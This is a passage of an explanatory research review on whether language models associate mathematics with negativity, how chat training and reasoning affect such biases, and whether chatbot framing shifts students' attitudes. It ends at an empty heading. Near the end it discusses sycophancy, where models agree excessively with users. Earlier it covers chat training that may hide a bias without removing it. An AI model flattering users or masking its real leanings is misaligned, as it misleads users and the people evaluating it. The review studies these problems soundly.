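Retraining the embedding once for every article would take too long, so the researchers estimated each article's contribution mathematically from the original embedding. To check the estimates, they removed the articles with the largest estimated contributions and retrained. The estimates closely predicted the actual changes (r² of at least 0.985).

Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, cut the association of science with men and the arts with women from 1.35 to 0.11 in one common type of embedding. The embedding did no worse on a standard test of word analogies, so the removal had not just damaged it. The effect depended on the choice of articles. Of 40 sets chosen for their estimated effect, 38 changed the result significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. The experiments also tested how musical instruments and weapons were associated with pleasantness,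 which is closer to the question about mathematics.

Most of the influential articles made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, strengthened the association. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones. Brunet and colleagues reduced the effect by 40% when they removed the top ten articles chosen with their own method from a small Wikipedia collection, but by only 4% when they removed the top ten chosen with a version of PMI. A search for sentences with both "math" and "boring" could therefore miss much of the text that connects the two.

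The drop may be so large partly because many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", words that were among the rarest in the test. A few articles can change a rare word's vector a lot, which also changes the effect size. So the experiment is strong evidence that text causes the association, but weaker evidence that a few articles cause most of it. "Math" and "boring" are common words, and a language model learns from far more text than one newspaper, so weakening the association between them would probably require deleting much more text.

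None of the studies of mathematics in language models includes an experiment of this kind. Outsiders could not run one on OpenAI's models, because they have neither the text nor the means to repeat the training. With an open model, researchers could train three matched versions: one on all the text, one with passages that describe mathematics negatively removed, and one with an equal number of other passages about mathematics removed at random. Each version would need several training runs, because Brunet and colleagues found that even embeddings trained on identical text differ noticeably from run to run.

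If only the second version stopped answering "boring", the negative passages would be the cause. If all three versions still gave that answer, the association would have to come from less direct sources, such as the tone of writing about school in general. Using a small model would make the experiment affordable, but the result might not carry over to large ones. The hardest part would be deciding which passages count as negative. For example, a novel in which a girl dreads algebra but ends up loving it would have to be classified as either negative or not.

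## Does chat training remove the associations or only hide them?

Most people only use language models that have been through chat training after learning to predict text. Chat training could weaken a model's negative association with mathematics, or it could only make the model less likely to express it. If the association is only hidden, it may reappear when someone asks in a different way.

### How chat training changes answers

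Developers usually start with example answers. People write or select good replies to many kinds of request, and the model trains to predict those replies, much as it earlier trained to predict web pages. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use their choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

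P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If this step works perfectly, the probability of an answer y becomes

new(y) = old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

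This can change how a chatbot describes mathematics even if raters have no opinion about the subject. Suppose they like a pleasant tone, so that pleasant answers score one point more than unpleasant ones on every subject, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a pleasant answer by e², or about 7.4. If 60% of the model's answers about math and 20% of its answers about art were unpleasant before training, those figures fall to 17% and 3%. The chatbot now sounds fairly positive about both subjects, but the odds of an unpleasant answer are still six times as high for math as for art.

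In this invented case, chat training hides the difference between the subjects without removing it. The results of real training are less clear-cut because it changes internal settings that the model also uses for other requests. Its effects may or may not spread to tasks that the raters never saw.

### Why were GPT-4's answers milder?

GPT-4 rated "math" 3.3, while GPT-3 had rated it 1.8. Chat training may have raised the rating by giving GPT-4 a pleasant tone. The increase could also come from training on more text, including more enthusiastic writing about mathematics, or from GPT-4's greater size, which may have let it learn more varied associations. The 2023 comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the models probably differed in all three ways and OpenAI has not published the details.

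Some of the results narrow the possible explanations a little. ChatGPT had also been through chat training and still rated "math" 2.0, so OpenAI's chat training of early 2023 was not always enough to produce milder answers. A uniform rise in ratings doesn't fit well either, because valence labels are relative and "math" would have kept its negative label, whereas GPT-4's label was neutral. However, ratings can't go above 5, so a strong general rise could still have brought the rating for "math" closer to the rest.

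A better test would compare the same model before and after chat training. A model without chat training can't reliably follow an instruction to list three words, but it can finish a sentence. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without chat training clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others, while only some of the chat-trained models did. Researchers could do the same with "Math is" and "Art is".

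### Direct questions and indirect tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinion, from implicit bias, which shows up only in indirect tasks. The best known of these is the timed Implicit Association Test. Language models can show a similar gap. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, gives the example of a model that rejects the premise when asked whether men are better at leadership, but may still link men with leadership in other tasks.

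Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested this gap in eight chat-trained models. GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. When a question did not contain enough information to choose between people from different groups, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of words and two options, such as "boy" and "girl", and told it to write one of the options after each word. For school subjects, the score is

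bias = (share of "girl" words from the humanities) + (share of "boy" words from the sciences) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven sciences, including math, and "girl" after five of seven humanities, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Five is 150% more than two, so Bai and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe GPT-4 as "250% more likely" to associate science with boys. Their figure also comes from this single answer.

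The averages over 50 runs are better evidence. In their supplement, Bai and colleagues report science scores of 0.68 for GPT-4, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.55 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.22 for the largest Llama 2 model. Two rewordings of the instruction raised GPT-4's score to 0.79 and 0.77. The three smallest models scored close to zero, with margins of error that include zero, although Bai and colleagues report in the main text that the stereotype appears in all eight models "without exception".

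Across all 21 stereotypes, the average score rose with size among the Llama 2 models, from 0.03 to 0.13 to 0.25. It was also higher for GPT-4 (0.39) than for GPT-3.5 (0.23). This is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was milder about mathematics because it was larger. The evidence is weak partly because small models may score near zero by doing the task badly.

More recent models show the same gap. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

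High scores on this test don't necessarily mean strong associations. The model must choose between two options, so even a slight lean towards "boy" for physics can produce "boy" nearly every time. Bai and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted decisions, such as which of two people should study science. For GPT-4, a one-point rise in the bias score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so the word pairs it had already listed could have influenced its decision.

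These studies are mostly about groups of people. Even the results on science concern who is supposed to be good at it or interested in it, not whether it is pleasant, so applying them to the association between "math" and "boring" is an inference.

It is also unclear whether the free association task is a direct or an indirect test. Abramski and colleagues treat word associations as a measure of implicit bias because people's free associations correlate with their stable implicit attitudes. However, the 2023 instruction also asked for ratings, and asking a model to rate "math" is quite direct. Chat training may therefore have changed GPT-4's ratings more than its words, which still included "frustrating" and "intimidating". Researchers could easily run a purely indirect test by listing pleasant and unpleasant words in random order and having a model write "math" or "art" after each one.

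### What happens when models reason first?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), Lee and Lai used the length of these steps in place of human reaction times. They told a model to sort words for men under mathematics and words for women under the arts, or the other way round, then gave it one word to sort, such as "brother". The task is equally simple either way, so longer reasoning when words for women go under mathematics suggests that this pairing conflicts with something the model has learned.

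The table gives the average number of tokens in the reasoning. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Model | Men with mathematics | Women with mathematics | Effect size, mathematics | Effect size, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 124 | 160 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 169 | 188 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88 | 102 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
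| DeepSeek-R1 | 186 | 214 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 260 | 193 | −0.74 | −0.56 |

Four of the five models used more tokens to go against the stereotype than to go along with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason, because 88% of its reasoning discussed how the task related to bias, compared with less than 4% for the other models they could check. But this did not fully explain the token counts, and they leave the mechanism unresolved.

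All five models needed more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them, though the effect was smallest in Claude (0.24, against 0.72 to 1.45 for the others). So whatever reversed Claude's pattern for men and mathematics did not reverse this one. Developers have good reason to train a model away from gender stereotypes, but little reason to train it away from a dislike of insects. A dislike of mathematics is arguably closer to a dislike of insects, since it insults no one.

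Apsel and Jones found a similar split in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They ran the word-pairing test on 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues, with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
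| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison used the same model with reasoning turned on and off, but the GPT comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, tends to appear with words like "damage", and "restore" with words like "peace". The models paired words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference in any model family. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning helps a model apply values that its developers emphasised in training, and that developers don't train models to treat words like "cause" fairly.

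This is the closest published test to the case of "math", which also tends to appear with negative words in complaints about school. If "math" behaves like "cause", reasoning will not help much. However, the test used only eight such words, and none of them was a school subject. Many people also have real opinions about mathematics, but not about "cause".

### A positive tone in longer texts

Chatbots can sound almost constantly positive in ordinary use, which seems to conflict with their negative associations with mathematics. De Duro, Franchino and colleagues, who again include Stella, collected 33,000 texts in English and Italian from seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, for *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked each model what it thought about climate change, global warming or health misinformation,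 and told it to write as much as possible. All the models tended to have a strong positivity bias, and the researchers worry that this could play down serious subjects.

To measure emotion, they counted the words in each text that a dictionary links to an emotion such as joy or fear, and compared the count with random selections of emotional words from the same dictionary:

z = (count in the text − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

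A z-score above 1.96 means the text contains significantly more words linked to that emotion than a random selection would. Suppose a text contains 18 words linked to trust, and random selections contain 10 on average with a standard deviation of 3. Then z is about 2.7, so the text counts as rich in trust.

The comparison is with a dictionary rather than with human writing on the same topics. People might also use many positive words when they write about climate change, especially when they propose solutions. GPT-3.5's most frequent words on the subject included "sustainable", "action" and "future", which suggest a focus on remedies more than a cheerful view of the problem. De Duro and colleagues leave the comparison with human texts to later work.

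Even if the positivity bias is as strong as reported, it is compatible with negative associations to single words. A chatbot might write, "Math can be frustrating, but with patience and practice you can build confidence and enjoy solving problems." A word count would classify that sentence as positive because most of its emotional words are pleasant, yet it links math to frustration first. A list of three words is too short to follow a complaint with encouragement in this way. The positive tone could even depend on the negative association, since reassuring readers about mathematics assumes that they need it.

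None of the 33,000 texts is about a school subject. A similar collection on math, history and art would show whether models write equally upbeat texts about all three, and whether the texts about math contain more reassurance.

### Ways to change an association

The simplest method is to instruct the model. Bai and colleagues added a standing instruction for GPT-4 to treat people equally whatever their race, gender, religion and so on. Its average score on the word-pairing test fell from 0.40 to 0.24, a substantial drop for one sentence, but more than half of the bias remained. The researchers call it a pilot study and report no side effects, good or bad. An instruction doesn't change the underlying model, so it works only while it is in place.

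A follow-up question may also help. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed a word-pairing task and was then asked the question in the title. It immediately identified the bias in its own pairings. This is a single example, and the biased list had already appeared on the screen. A student who asks about math and is told that it is boring is unlikely to think of asking such a question. Turning on reasoning removes the need to ask, but it takes more computing time, and the results for "cause" and "restore" suggest that it may have no effect on the associations with mathematics.

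Developers can also train the model further on balanced examples. For mathematics, they could collect sentences about different school subjects and rewrite them so that each subject appears equally often with "boring", "fun", "difficult" and "useful". Unlike an instruction, this changes the model itself. But balanced text does not guarantee balanced answers. In the OLMo 3 study by Gadhia and colleagues, chat training on text with only slightly more female words than male ones still made the model much more likely to portray a worker as a woman. Developers would therefore have to test the trained model rather than rely on word counts. They would also have to check for damage elsewhere, because a model trained to call every subject equally difficult might give poor advice to a student choosing courses.

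A more technical method changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers run the model on many unpleasant and many pleasant sentences about mathematics, and subtract one average activation from the other. The result is a direction v that roughly represents unpleasantness about mathematics. With v scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation h while the model is running:

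h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (5, 2) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 2). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and v probably captures more than the intended idea. It may also partly represent difficulty or distress in general, so removing it could change how the model responds to those too.

The middle layers are a sensible place to start making such a change. Bai and colleagues measured stereotypes in the activations of a small Llama 3 model at each of its 32 layers and compared them with the model's answers on the word-pairing test. The correlation across stereotypes was 0.73 at layer 13 but only 0.30 at the last layer, where it was not significant. These results are only correlational, because the researchers did not change the activations while the model was answering.

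None of these studies tried to change an association with a school subject. The obvious experiment is to try an instruction, balanced training and a change in activations on the same open model, and to repeat the free association task, the word-pairing test and some ordinary tutoring conversations after each.

### Would a cheerful model be better?

If one of these methods worked so well that a chatbot said only pleasant things about mathematics, a student who wrote, "I've studied for weeks and fractions still make me want to cry," might get a reply about how much fun fractions are. This would dismiss a real difficulty, and the student could reasonably conclude that the problem was theirs alone.

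Many chatbots have standing instructions to act as cheerful assistants. De Duro and colleagues argue that such measures can keep harmful content away from users but also limit a model's emotional range and push it to avoid delicate subjects, such as mental health. Bai and colleagues, writing about race, do not necessarily want a model with no bias at all, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes. Similarly, a model that had lost every link between mathematics and frustration might be worse at recognising a frustrated student.

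Chatbots need to know that many people find mathematics boring or frightening, even if they should not describe it that way themselves. A free association task can't distinguish this knowledge from a tendency to describe mathematics negatively, because "frustrating" is scored as negative whether the model would go on to discourage a student or help one. Developers who want to change the associations could add messages from struggling students to their tests and reject any change that makes the word lists more pleasant but the replies worse.

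## Can a chatbot's framing of mathematics change its users' attitudes?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a chatbot's framing of mathematics changes its users' attitudes. In 2023 Abramski and colleagues warned that exposure to the negative associations they had found could worsen math anxiety, but also thought that regular conversation with neutral models might reduce people's biases. In 2025 Ciringione and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understands how interaction with a model could reinforce anxiety and stereotypes about mathematics.

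The 2023 warning would come true only if chatbots described mathematics negatively in ordinary tutoring, not just in word association tests, and students absorbed that negativity, whether or not they noticed it. The effect would also have to outlast the conversation, since a few minutes of discouragement would do little harm. Experiments in other areas give good evidence that people absorb biases from AI systems, but there is little evidence that AI tutors describe mathematics negatively, and almost none on how long any effect would last.

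### Do chatbots disparage mathematics while tutoring?

The closest evidence comes from *MathBuddy*, in which Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) built a tutor that adapts to a student's emotions. They had several language models write tutors' replies for 327 conversations about mathematics, with and without information about the student's emotions, and had other models judge the replies. Between 86% and 100% of replies had the desired tone, depending on the model and the prompt. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, scored 100% every time.

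These results make it unlikely that AI tutors are often harsh with students. But a tutor can still disparage mathematics while being kind to the student. "Fractions are horrible, but you're doing really well" could get full marks for tone. Another limitation is that the judges were language models, and earlier work had found that such judges correlated poorly with the reference ratings. Kar and colleagues combined the verdicts of four models to make them more reliable.

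A better test would be to collect real tutoring conversations and count the sentences that describe mathematics as boring, frightening or enjoyable. Many conversations may contain none, because a student who asks how to factor x² + 5x + 6 mostly gets algebra. Such sentences seem more likely when a student asks which courses to take or writes that they hate the subject. If so, the students most exposed to a chatbot's framing would be those already anxious enough to bring it up.

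### What children learn from anxious teachers

People can pass on negative attitudes toward mathematics. The best-known study of this, *Female teachers' math anxiety affects girls' math achievement* (Beilock, Gunderson and colleagues, 2010), followed 17 female first- and second-grade teachers and their pupils for a school year. The pupils were 65 girls and 52 boys, according to the University of Chicago's *Female teachers can transfer fear of math and undermine girls' math performance*.

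At the start of the year, the teachers' math anxiety was unrelated to their pupils' achievement. By the end, girls with more anxious teachers tended to do worse and were more likely to believe that boys are better at mathematics, but boys' achievement was still unrelated to their teachers' anxiety. Memory Key's *Women teachers transfer their fear of doing math to girls* reports that girls who held the stereotype averaged 102 on the achievement test, compared with 108 for boys and for the other girls. Beilock and colleagues concluded that the teachers' anxiety affected girls' achievement by changing the girls' beliefs about who is good at mathematics.

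The study had only 17 anxiety scores to compare, because all pupils of a given teacher share that teacher's score. A correlation across 17 teachers has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of this size can detect only strong links and may exaggerate the ones it finds. The researchers also could not assign anxiety to teachers at random, so anxious teachers may have differed in other ways.

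Later research supports the general link. The review *Using Reappraisal to Improve Outcomes for STEM Teachers and Students* cites several studies in which teachers' math anxiety affected how they taught and, in turn, how well their students did. These studies provide weaker support for the difference between girls and boys, which needs its own replications.

It is also unclear what the anxious teachers did. They may have made discouraging remarks, or equally they may have rushed through difficult topics or avoided questions. In *How teacher behaviour in student‐teacher dyads relates to boys' and girls' mathematics*, boys' math anxiety was most closely associated with demanding, strict behaviour, while girls' was also associated with a lack of warmth. These behaviours concern how a teacher treats individual students rather than how the teacher describes mathematics.

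A chatbot probably isn't a role model in the way these teachers are. Scientific American's *Little girls are made of sugar and spice* explains that the researchers built on evidence that young children imitate adults of their own gender more than other adults. A chatbot also doesn't avoid topics such as fractions out of anxiety. If the teachers' influence came mainly from their example or from poorer lessons, the study would be weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot's wording.

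### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides more direct evidence that AI output can change people's judgements, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and the program answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. It reproduced the bias without exaggerating it when the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same slight lean towards "more sad", but it answered "more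 sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with that lean.

Next, 50 new people did the task alongside the biased program. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. With the program, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose to 56.3% on average and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer for the same faces, so they were not copying it. They may have come to see the faces as sadder or learned that the program usually answered "more sad".

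Another 50 people did the same task with answers from human partners, and their judgements barely changed. But this was not an equal comparison, because the human partners answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time, against the program's 65%. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing that they came from an AI, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups of 50 and misled them about their partner:

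| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 |
| AI | another person | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | another person | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the more biased answers and the AI label contributed. The label had an especially large effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. They changed about a third of their answers when they thought an AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% to 17% when they thought a person did. A student might therefore take a remark about mathematics more seriously from a chatbot than from a classmate, although a chatbot's opinion of mathematics is very different from its skill at a visual task.

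In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with the help of three programs. One was accurate, one was noisy and one overestimated by 25 points on average. Working with the biased program raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while the accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased program for five blocks. Their bias averaged about 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block.

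The third experiment is closest to the question about mathematics because the AI output contained no advice and only repeated an association. People chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Then they looked at pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for 1.5 seconds at a time. White men made up 85% of the people in the generator's pictures. Afterwards, people chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. Those who looked at abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no significant change.

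So even brief exposure to a one-sided association can shift a judgement a little. But few people have strong feelings about what a financial manager looks like, whereas a 15-year-old has spent years in mathematics lessons and has firm views about them. Glickman and Sharot are particularly concerned about children, whose ideas are easier to change, but they tested only adults and did not test whether the effects lasted.

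AI output can also weaken a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people took part in four experiments. They chose character traits to fit unfamiliar faces, first alone and then with recommendations from what they believed was an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes strengthened participants' own stereotyping, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it.

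Stereotypical advice influenced people more than counter-stereotypical advice. In the second experiment, people's choices contained 46% as much bias as the stereotypical recommendations, but only 29% as much as the counter-stereotypical ones. If attitudes to mathematics work similarly, a tutor that agrees with a student's dislike of the subject would have more influence than one that contradicts it. However, Allan and colleagues measured people's choices while the recommendations were still on the screen, so the results may reflect compliance more than changed beliefs.

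### Writing with a slanted assistant

Attitudes to school subjects are more like opinions than judgements about faces or dots. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether autocomplete suggestions could change opinions. Across two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays in an app that resembled a word processor.

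The first experiment was about standardized testing in schools. As people typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept or ignore. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who had written without help. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, adds that the shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect than the suggestions.

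In the second experiment, the researchers asked people for their views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Most people didn't notice, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference.

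*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already influenced which ideas they considered. If an assistant's suggestions for an essay on "My experience with mathematics" kept bringing up dreaded exams, a student might write about exams and never mention the puzzle they enjoyed last week.

Warnings worked better when the attempt to persuade was open. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds on economic questions. It persuaded people less when they had first read that it was biased against their political party. People may find it easier to resist an argument than a suggestion that appears while they are writing a sentence. Negative remarks about mathematics in a tutoring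 session would be more like the suggestions, since the student is focused on the problem.

These experiments make the worry about mathematics plausible, but all of them used AI systems that researchers had set up to promote one side. An ordinary tutoring chatbot has no such instruction and may call algebra tedious once an hour or never. The writing experiments also measured only short-term changes in opinion, so they don't show whether those changes last even a week.

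### Do AI tutors make students more anxious?

Studies of AI tutoring mostly suggest that it reduces math anxiety, which might be expected to rise if chatbots' framing of mathematics did serious harm. *Inteligencia artificial generativa y aprendizaje matemático* (2026), a review of generative AI in mathematics education, found that math anxiety fell consistently across three cultural contexts, but found no statistically significant overall effect on motivation. *How Does AI-Assisted Teaching Influence K–12 Student Learning?*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies in schools, found a large overall benefit but also no significant effect on motivation.

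Pooled results for AI in education can look implausibly large. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, combined 228 studies across all subjects and found a correlation of 0.51 between the use of AI and students' psychological functioning. This usually converts to a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be very large for a classroom intervention. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.25 to 0.72, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

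Large randomised trials tend to find much smaller effects, at least on achievement. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where some students used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. How a tutor describes mathematics presumably matters less than having the tutor at all, so any effect of framing on attitudes could be even smaller.

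Interviews suggest that many students feel no more confident after working with an AI tutor. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) tested a tutor for mathematical proofs. Eleven students reported no real change in their confidence and seven reported a slight increase. Some of the seven felt less anxious about starting their homework. One student was more confident in the solution but unsure whether they were more confident in their own ability, and a single question about confidence would not separate the two.

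A chatbot might reduce math anxiety because much of that anxiety concerns being judged by others, and classmates don't see mistakes made in a private chat. *The positive psychology of AI*, a review of research on students learning English, attributes the usual drop in anxiety to private, low-stakes practice. It also describes an exception in which students' average speaking anxiety rose from 15.3 to 16.8 after they used an AI tool. The review suggests that an inflexible interface or overly demanding tasks could be responsible. Mathematics software could have the same problems.

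Surveys can't settle the question, because anxious students may use chatbots more. *The More Anxious, the More Dependent?* reports a survey of 391 high-school students about their math anxiety and their intention to use AI for mathematics problems. If highly anxious students were twice as likely as others to ask a chatbot for help, chatbot users would be more anxious on average than non-users, even if the chatbots had no effect on anxiety or reduced it slightly.

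### Separating help from wording

Most of these studies compare students who have an AI tutor with students who have a different kind of support or none. A difference between the groups could come from the help, from the way the tutor talks about mathematics, or from both. If the two effects simply add up, then

total effect on anxiety = effect of help + effect of wording

Good results for AI tutors don't prove that their wording is harmless. Suppose that getting unstuck on homework lowers a student's anxiety by 0.3 standard deviations, while the tutor's negative remarks raise it by 0.1. A trial would show a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, even though the same help without the remarks would have lowered anxiety by 0.3.

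Poor exam results don't prove that a chatbot's wording is harmful either. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students solved more practice problems with an unrestricted chatbot, but did worse than their peers on a later exam without it. The likely reason is that the chatbot did too much of the students' work, which could happen however warmly it described mathematics.

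Too much help from a chatbot could make mathematics more boring. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. That research was not about mathematics lessons, but a student who found algebra duller after a month with a chatbot might be reacting to the loss of help rather than to hearing mathematics called boring.

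Good teaching can reduce mathematics anxiety without any change in how people talk about mathematics. *How to reduce mathematics anxiety* (2026), a meta-analysis of treatments, separates programmes that teach mathematical skills from programmes that address the anxiety itself. A chatbot tutor can do both in one conversation, so researchers have to hold the teaching constant to measure the effect of its wording.

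### A trial that would answer the question

The cleanest test would give each student one of two versions of an AI tutor, with the same problems, hints and corrections, that differ only in how they describe mathematics. One version might introduce factoring with "Most people find this part tedious, but let's get through it", and the other with "This part uses the pattern from the last problem". Researchers would assign the versions at random, so that any differences between the groups in earlier anxiety, ability and experience of mathematics would be due to chance.

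Researchers should write the framing sentences in advance and insert them into otherwise identical lessons. A model instructed to be negative about mathematics might also give shorter hints or praise students less, which would again make it hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the help. Comparing the students' progress and the accuracy of the hints would show whether the two versions taught equally well.

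The number of students depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Each group needs about 390 students for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

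These effects are small in everyday terms. Math anxiety scores among the 70 psychology students tested by Ciringione and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 13 points, so an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be less than 3 points on their questionnaire. A single student would hardly notice that difference, but it could matter across millions of users.

The larger sample would also make a null result more informative. If the two groups ended with the same average anxiety, 390 students per group would rule out effects above about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, and 1,570 would rule out effects above about 0.07. The teacher study might suggest that framing affects girls more than boys, but the trial would need the larger sample to detect even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects.

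A trial of this size is feasible. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who practised mathematics with or without AI support and took a test a week later. Measuring anxiety before the trial as well as after it would reduce the sample needed, by roughly half if the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusted for the first. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would require 2.2 times as many students, assuming 25 per class and a modest similarity between classmates (an intraclass correlation of 0.05).

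Students would complete a math anxiety questionnaire, rate how much they enjoy mathematics and do a free association task at the start, right after the last session and a few months later. The associations would show whether students had started using the tutor's words to describe mathematics, and the last measurement would test whether any effect lasts. It would also help to record what students do, such as whether they attempt optional problems or choose another mathematics course, because some might repeat the tutor's words without changing their behaviour.

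Telling children that mathematics is tedious to see whether it hurts them is ethically difficult. Researchers could begin with adult volunteers and mild remarks, and stop the trial early if anxiety rose sharply. For children, they could compare a tutor's normal output with an edited version that leaves out negative descriptions of mathematics, so no child would hear anything worse than usual. But if the normal tutor rarely disparages mathematics, the two versions would be nearly identical and the trial would probably find nothing. Before recruiting students, researchers should therefore count how often such remarks occur in real tutoring conversations.

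## Do users' attitudes feed back into what models say?

Chatbots often agree with their users, so a student who complains that math is boring may well get a reply that agrees. For a feedback loop to exist, the student's attitude would also have to change what the model tells other students, which can happen only through training. Developers might train a later model on users' ratings and chats, or on web pages that earlier models helped to write. No published study appears to have traced an attitude to mathematics through any of these kinds of training data. The available experiments are about personal advice, politics, gender and the retelling of stories.

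### Agreement within a conversation

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with a user "sycophancy". After a student writes "math is so boring", the model is more likely to agree. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the remark doesn't affect its replies to the next student.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as one case of models' broader tendency to revise their answers when given new information. Models deferred to a claim more readily when it appeared better supported or came from a source described as reliable. When such a source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models agreed with the source more often than with the user.

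This suggests that giving a tutor reliable sources could keep it from agreeing with some negative remarks about mathematics. If a student writes "everyone hates math", a tutor with the PISA results in its instructions can cite them to show that many students like it. A source can't contradict "I find math boring", because the student is describing their own experience. A good reply would accept that the student is bored without agreeing that mathematics is boring. A test that counted both as sycophancy would make a tutor look biased for acknowledging the student's boredom.

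The paper also warns that reducing sycophancy may make a model less responsive to context in general, and in a tutor that harm would outweigh the benefit.

### What memory adds

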